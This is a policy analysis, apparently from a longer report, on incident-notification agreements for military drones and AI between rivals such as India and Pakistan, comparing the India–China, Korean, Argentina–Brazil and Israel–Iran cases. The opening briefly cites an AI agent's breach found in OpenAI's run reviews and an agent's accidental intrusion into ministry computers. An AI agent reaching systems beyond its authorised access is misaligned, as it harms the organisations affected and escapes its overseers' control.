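This reply is much weaker for software. OpenAI needed a review covering "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" to find its own agent's breach, according to Information Age. The reply is also weaker for armed groups that launch drones from hidden sites, since their sponsor may not know about each flight or may not want to. A right to ask questions, like the one in the 2007 agreement, would let Pakistan raise an intrusion before India had noticed it, though India might still honestly answer that it did not know.

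A government could also order an attack and then blame the AI. Clause 5 reduces the benefit of doing so, because a notice does not excuse a deliberate act or oblige the victim to hold its fire. A written notice gives details that the other side can check against radar records and wreckage. A state that repeatedly blamed the same malfunction would also soon lose credibility.

Those checks work over time, but an attacker may need to deceive its rival only once. If Pakistan held back for twenty minutes because India had reported a stray drone, India could use those minutes to launch a larger attack, and proof of the lie would come too late. Honest reports, on the other hand, might not be believed. Pakistan rejected the findings of India's inquiry into the 2022 misfire even though the missile was unarmed and nobody died. It would be even less likely to believe that software was to blame for a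 strike that killed soldiers.

Armed forces may object that reports would reveal the weaknesses of their systems. Clause 3 limits the first notice mostly to facts the other side could observe and does not require the sender to explain the cause. Khan suggests a protocol that would require more explanation, with each side clarifying which systems it had engaged, what it had misidentified and which signals had been "spoofed", or faked to deceive it. These details would make an incident easier to understand, but they would also reveal to a rival which of its deceptions had worked.

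Even the shorter notice can reveal military information. If Pakistan had been jamming satellite signals near Poonch at 2 a.m., a report that an Indian drone got lost there at that time would suggest to Pakistan that the jamming had worked. A year of such reports would show how often Indian drones failed and where. The two sides could agree to keep the notices confidential, as they do with notices of missile tests, but that would hide the pattern only from third parties.

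Network incidents create a sharper conflict of interest. A notice that an agent has entered a ministry's computers helps the victim cut off access, as Services Australia did when it took its portal offline. India's or Pakistan's intelligence service might prefer to keep that access open for its own use. Clause 1 exempts operations that a government has ordered, because neither country would otherwise sign it. An agency that learned of a company's accidental intrusion could therefore take over the access, call it an authorised operation and report nothing.

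## Other pairs of rivals

A duty to report a stray drone is useful only if someone on the other side reads the report. Indian and Chinese officers probably would read it, since their armies talk often. But North Korea has not answered South Korea's calls for years, and Israel and Iran have no official line of communication. Argentina and Brazil cooperate more closely than any of these pairs and let each other's engineers inspect their nuclear plants.

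### India and China

India and China fought a border war in 1962 and have never agreed where the border runs. The Line of Actual Control (LAC) separates the land each holds, but the two armies disagree about its position in many places.

Four agreements govern how Indian and Chinese forces behave along the Line of Actual Control. In 1993 both countries promised to respect the line and not to use force. The 1996 agreement bans either side from opening fire within 2 kilometres of the line or flying combat aircraft within 10 kilometres of it without permission, and it requires notice of exercises involving more than about 5,000 troops. A 2005 protocol requires patrols that meet face to face to stop, show restraint and return to their bases. The 2013 agreement bans troops from following the other side's patrols in areas where the two countries disagree about where the line runs.

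On 15 June 2020, Indian and Chinese soldiers fought with clubs and stones in the Galwan valley in Ladakh. Twenty Indians died, and China later acknowledged four deaths. ABP Live's *India-China Review Border Talks In Ladakh, Reaffirm Peace Along LAC* describes the clash as the most serious in over four decades. The soldiers had guns but did not fire them, and India's foreign minister said at the time that this followed the 1996 and 2005 agreements. The ban on firing probably saved lives, even though the wider promise not to use force had failed. The ban may have been easier to keep because a soldier always knows whether he has fired his gun, but can sincerely believe that the other side crossed the de facto border first.

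Repairing the damage took more than four years. In October 2024 India and China agreed on patrols at the last two points of confrontation in Ladakh and pulled back their troops. A year later neither army was patrolling the buffer zones at the other five points, according to The New Indian Express' *India, China Corps Commanders meet, agree to maintain peace and tranquillity*. Each country still had 50,000 to 60,000 troops along the line, according to Indian Defense News' *India, China Reaffirm Commitment To Border Peace During Ladakh Corps Commander Talks* (2025).

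In July and August 2026 a new confrontation developed farther east, at Taksing in the Indian state of Arunachal Pradesh. India and China responded with more contact. On 25 August they agreed to add two meeting points for senior commanders and two military hotlines, according to Xinhua's *China-India boundary meeting reaches 8-point consensus* (2026). Their corps commanders, who had met 23 times in Ladakh since 2020, held talks in Arunachal Pradesh on 6 September, as The Indian Express' *India, China Corps Commanders hold talks in Arunachal Pradesh* (2026) reported.

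Indian and Chinese military commanders met again in the second week of November, in talks believed to have lasted more than a week, according to Hindustan Times' *India-China military commanders’ talks focus on border management, outstanding issues along LAC*. They discussed rules for troops who meet on the ground and ways to communicate. The Sentinel's *India-China Hold Second Round of Military Talks Along Arunachal Pradesh Frontier* says a former head of India's border police reportedly confirmed face-offs at several places in October. The September talks had therefore not stopped the confrontations, though they may have helped prevent violence.

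None of the eight points agreed in August concerns AI. The dispute over where the LAC runs would complicate a rule on drones. If India programmed its drones to stay 10 kilometres back from the LAC, they would follow India's map, and a Chinese radar crew using China's map might find one 3 kilometres away, or already across. The crew could conclude that the software had failed or that India was cheating, even though the drone had done what India promised.

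The buffer zones in Ladakh offer a better basis, because both armies already keep their patrols out of them. The two sides could record the coordinates of each zone's corners and ban all drones from it, whether controlled by software or by soldiers. Either army could then check compliance with radar, without settling who owns the land. Both armies would lose some surveillance, but satellites could replace part of it.

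### North and South Korea

The two Koreas have no peace treaty. The armistice that stopped their war in 1953 created the Military Demarcation Line, which runs through a demilitarised zone. At a summit in Pyongyang in September 2018, they signed a military agreement stricter than anything India and Pakistan have for the Line of Control. It stopped exercises near the line, set up no-fly zones and removed guard posts from the demilitarised zone (Shin, 2026, *South Korea weighs restoring inter-Korean military pact*). Drones had to stay 15 kilometres from the line in the east and 10 kilometres in the west.

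The agreement lasted about five years. In November 2023, after North Korea launched a spy satellite, South Korea suspended the no-fly zones, and the North then abandoned the whole agreement. The South suspended the rest in June 2024.

North Korea has also shown displeasure by refusing to answer its telephone lines with South Korea. In the summer of 2021 it answered calls for about two weeks, then stopped when the South held its annual exercises with the United States. It started answering again that October, according to TRT World's *Two Koreas restore hotline despite North's missile tests*, and stopped again in April 2023. India and Pakistan, by contrast, apparently kept up their weekly military call even during the Kargil conflict.

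Lee Jae Myung, who became South Korea's president in June 2025, promised that August to restore the 2018 agreement in phases without waiting for the North. His government broadly agreed on halting exercises near the line, Shin reports, but the armed forces hesitated over the no-fly zones. Army divisions and corps had resumed drone flights there in 2024 and would have to restrict them again. In February 2026 the military was still studying whether high-altitude drones or satellites could replace those flights, according to *Defense Ministry assures no gap in military readiness* (Jeong, 2026). If the South restored the zones alone, it would give up surveillance without getting a promise from the North in return.

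South Korea's government kept pursuing a restored no-fly zone partly because of drone flights by South Korean civilians. North Korea complained of drones from the South in September 2025 and January 2026, and Seoul expressed regret over the civilian flights. Korea JoongAng Daily's *South to seek to reinstate 2018 inter-Korean military pact* (2026) reported plans to bring back the zone and strengthen penalties for unauthorised flights. It is unconfirmed whether Seoul has since restored the zone.

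On 21 September 2026, mines in the demilitarised zone injured three South Korean soldiers. South Korea and the United Nations Command, the American-led force that helps oversee the armistice, concluded that North Korea had planted them on the southern side of the border. North Korea denied it. Its troops were already building fences and laying mines along the border, and South Korean forces were responding with warning broadcasts and warning shots when those troops crossed it. South Korean figures in The Korea Times' *North Korean troops cross inter-Korean border about 40 times* (2026) add up to roughly 90 crossings between August and late November.

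Some of these crossings may result from honest disagreement about where the line is. Many of the old boundary markers have disappeared, and South Korean officials think the North may be using its own version of the line, according to The Korea Times' *S. Korea urges NK to stop border escalation acts* (2026). On 23 October, Seoul formally proposed military talks to agree on the line's location and restore telephone links. North Korea had ignored a similar offer the previous November, according to ABC News' *South Korea proposes military talks with North Korea* (2026). The UN secretary-general later called for the two militaries to resume contact, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *UN urges inter-Korean hotline revival as DMZ tensions grow*.

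One channel did work for a time. NK News, a specialist site, reported that the UN Command had contacted the North's army after the explosion to arrange their first face-to-face meeting since 2019, to discuss what had happened and where the markers stood. Its unnamed sources said the contacts stopped after Seoul publicly demanded an apology. The UN Command declined to comment on whether the demand was the cause, so the link is plausible but unproven.

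If this account is right, the episode supports a rule that reporting an AI incident is not an admission of fault. A government that demands a public apology along with the facts is unlikely to get the facts from its rival. The Korean case also suggests naming a third party to carry messages when one side stops answering. For India and Pakistan, that might be a neutral government, though India would be reluctant because it dislikes outside mediation.

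The Korean drone dispute is also a reason to cover private operators. A civilian with a cheap drone can cause a diplomatic crisis, and a promise that bound only the armed forces would not have covered the flights in that dispute.

The Korea Times' *Lee vows to seek measures to reduce military tensions with N. Korea* (2026) reports that Lee used his Armed Forces Day speech on 1 October 2026 to promise to look for practical ways to reduce tension with the North. In the same speech, he promised wider military use of AI and teams of crewed and uncrewed vehicles. South Korea was proposing talks about maps and telephones while planning more of the systems that a future agreement would have to cover.

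### Argentina and Brazil

Argentina and Brazil competed for leadership of South America, and in the 1970s and early 1980s their military governments rapidly expanded their nuclear programmes. Foreign governments, especially the US government, feared that either country might build a bomb, but neither did. The two countries now run the world's only nuclear inspection agency that belongs to two countries, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC).

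The return of elected governments, in Argentina in 1983 and in Brazil in 1985, helped make this possible. Presidents Raúl Alfonsín and José Sarney got on well, and in 1985 they jointly committed both countries to peaceful uses of nuclear energy. Relations were already improving, and the elected leaders took them much further. In *ABACC to the future* (2022), Dunlap, a historian of Latin America, traces the thaw to the period of military rule. The two countries settled a bitter dispute over hydroelectric dams in 1979, and their military presidents signed a nuclear cooperation agreement the next year.

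From the mid-1980s, a technical group of engineers from Argentina and Brazil met every month, alternating between the two countries, to work out a common system of accounting for nuclear material. In November 1990 the two governments adopted that system and began inspecting each other, according to a chronology in Nuclear Engineering International. On 18 July 1991 they created the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), under an agreement that also banned nuclear explosive devices. That December they signed an agreement with the IAEA, which inspects alongside ABACC. Both countries later joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

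Argentine specialists inspect Brazilian plants, and Brazilians inspect Argentine ones. They spend most of their time working at nuclear facilities in their own countries, so they know what such a plant should look like and where material could go missing. They check the nuclear material accounts, weigh material, take samples and monitor the plants with cameras. ABACC reports that in 2025 it had 98 inspectors and carried out 119 inspections of 75 facilities. Dunlap puts its budget at about $5 million a year, which the two governments split equally.

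Two of the agency's directors told Dunlap that the agency had needed compatible technical systems, political and military confidence, and a willingness to accept strict inspection. Dunlap doubts that the model would suit the Koreas or the Middle East, where one rival has nuclear weapons and the other does not, but he wonders whether it might suit India and Pakistan. He argues that the two countries must have needed a good deal of mutual confidence to live as nuclear-armed neighbours for nearly 25 years.

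That is doubtful, because fear of retaliation could also explain the 25 years. India and Pakistan also have weapons programmes to hide, whereas Argentina and Brazil had given up the option of building a bomb by the time they created the agency. Fear of inspections had already made India wary in the 1988 negotiations. Dunlap himself thinks willingness to accept inspections would be the hardest condition to meet.

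Computing sites would be harder to inspect than nuclear sites in one respect. An inspector can weigh uranium and check the amount against the records, but counting chips does not reveal what they have been computing. An Indian engineer who knew enough to find a hidden training run in a Pakistani data centre could also learn how Pakistan's systems worked, or steal a model. The monthly meetings of engineers would be easier to copy. Without visiting each other's sites, Indian and Pakistani specialists could try to agree on how to measure a data centre's size, which they would need to do anyway for a no-attack list.

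### Israel and Iran

Israel and Iran have no agreement protecting nuclear sites and no diplomatic relations. Israel is widely believed to have nuclear weapons but has never confirmed it, and it has not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Iran belongs to the treaty and denies seeking a bomb. As a member, it had declared nuclear sites to the IAEA and accepted inspections.

Israel attacked several of those sites between 13 and 24 June 2025, and the United States bombed three on 22 June. The IAEA halted its inspections when the attacks began and withdrew its inspectors at the end of the month. Iran had agreed to a visit to an enrichment plant at Isfahan but cancelled it after the first strikes, according to The New Arab's *UN unable to inspect Iran nuclear sites after US-Israeli attacks*. That September, Iran and the agency agreed on new inspection procedures. Iran declared the deal void in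 November, according to what the Iranian news site Tabnak presents as the text of an IAEA report.

Nuclear facilities were attacked again in the war that began on 28 February 2026, during which Iran struck data centres in the Gulf. By November inspectors had visited only the Bushehr power plant. Khaleej Times' *Iran says will not allow UN inspections of damaged nuclear sites* (2026) reports that Iran's deputy foreign minister said inspectors could not see the damaged sites until the war had permanently ended. He suspected that the request to see them was meant to test how well American weapons had worked.

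The bombing badly damaged Iran's facilities. The head of the IAEA, Rafael Grossi, told the Security Council in October 2026 that the agency had seen no attempt to repair them, The Straits Times reported in *UN nuclear inspectors see no evidence Iran repaired US-bombed sites* (2026). Before the attacks, the IAEA calculated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, fairly close to the 90 per cent needed for a weapon. But the attacks have left the uranium's whereabouts uncertain, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

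Declaring nuclear sites to inspectors did not protect Iran's sites, because Israel had never promised not to attack them. Grossi holds that nuclear facilities should never be attacked, but he cannot enforce this. Iran's experience strengthens the case for securing a promise of non-attack before governments declare their data centres to a monitor. It also gives states a reason not to bomb a declared data centre, because the monitors counting the chips there would probably lose access afterwards.

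### Whether rivals must first recognise each other

Formal recognition helps, but rivals can reach agreements without it. The two Koreas signed the 2018 agreement although South Korea's constitution claims the whole peninsula. The North's leader has since begun to call the South a separate and hostile state. This is closer to recognition than the old goal of reunification was, yet contact has become rarer. In 2022 Israel and Lebanon, which does not recognise Israel, settled their sea boundary through American mediators, who passed the documents between them.

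Diplomatic contact matters more, because somebody has to deliver the message. India and Pakistan exchange nuclear lists and missile-test notices through their diplomats, but Israel and Iran would have to use an intermediary. An intermediary could pass on an annual list but would be too slow to warn about a drone that had crossed a border minutes earlier.

Even a good intermediary could not give Israel a reason to sign. Israel regards Iran's nuclear programme as a threat that it may have to destroy, so a promise not to attack would take away an option it has used twice in two years. In the 1980s Pakistan could at least threaten India with retaliation in kind. Iran's missiles can reach Israel, but they did not deter the attacks. Israel's secrecy about its own nuclear weapons would be a smaller obstacle, since neither India nor Pakistan admitted to having any when they signed in 1988.

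### Comparison with India and Pakistan

| Pair | Recognition | Parity | Direct channels | Domestic cost of cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan | Yes | Similar arsenals; India has stronger conventional forces | DGMO hotline and diplomats | Low for routine exchanges, high for political talks |
| India and China | Yes | China is richer and stronger | Commanders' meetings, hotlines and border envoys | Moderate, and higher after clashes |
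| North and South Korea | Not formally | The North has nuclear weapons; the South is far richer | None that the North answers | High in the South after the mine blast; hard to judge in the North |
| Argentina and Brazil | Yes | Comparable nuclear programmes, no weapons | A permanent joint agency | Low |
| Israel and Iran | No | Only Israel is believed to have nuclear weapons | None official | Very high |

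India has signed agreements with a stronger rival, China, and a weaker one, Pakistan, so rivals don't need to be equally strong to agree on hotlines or advance notice. Parity matters more when an agreement requires them to give something up. South Korea's army objects to no-fly zones because it would lose drone surveillance, much as Pakistan objected to sparing Indian cities because it would lose a deterrent. Whichever side relied more on military AI would object to limiting it for the same reason.

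India and China had many channels of communication, but these did not prevent the clash at Galwan. Nine days earlier, on 6 June 2020, their corps commanders had met and agreed to ease the confrontation. The channels stayed open after the deaths, and the two armies used them to negotiate the later withdrawals. The Koreas, by contrast, lost their telephone lines before their agreement collapsed, and had no direct way to sort out what had happened when the mines exploded.

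None of the agreements or talks described here deals with AI, though any of these governments may have raised the subject in private or elsewhere. Domestic politics would probably influence which of them could start discussing it. Dunlap notes that ABACC is largely unknown even in Argentina and Brazil, and few voters are likely to object to its accounting for uranium. In Seoul, an opposition lawmaker released the latest figures on border crossings and called for a firm response. A South Korean president who proposed sharing data about military AI with the North would immediately face similar criticism. Indian and Chinese commanders, by contrast, could add a question about stray drones to meetings they already hold.
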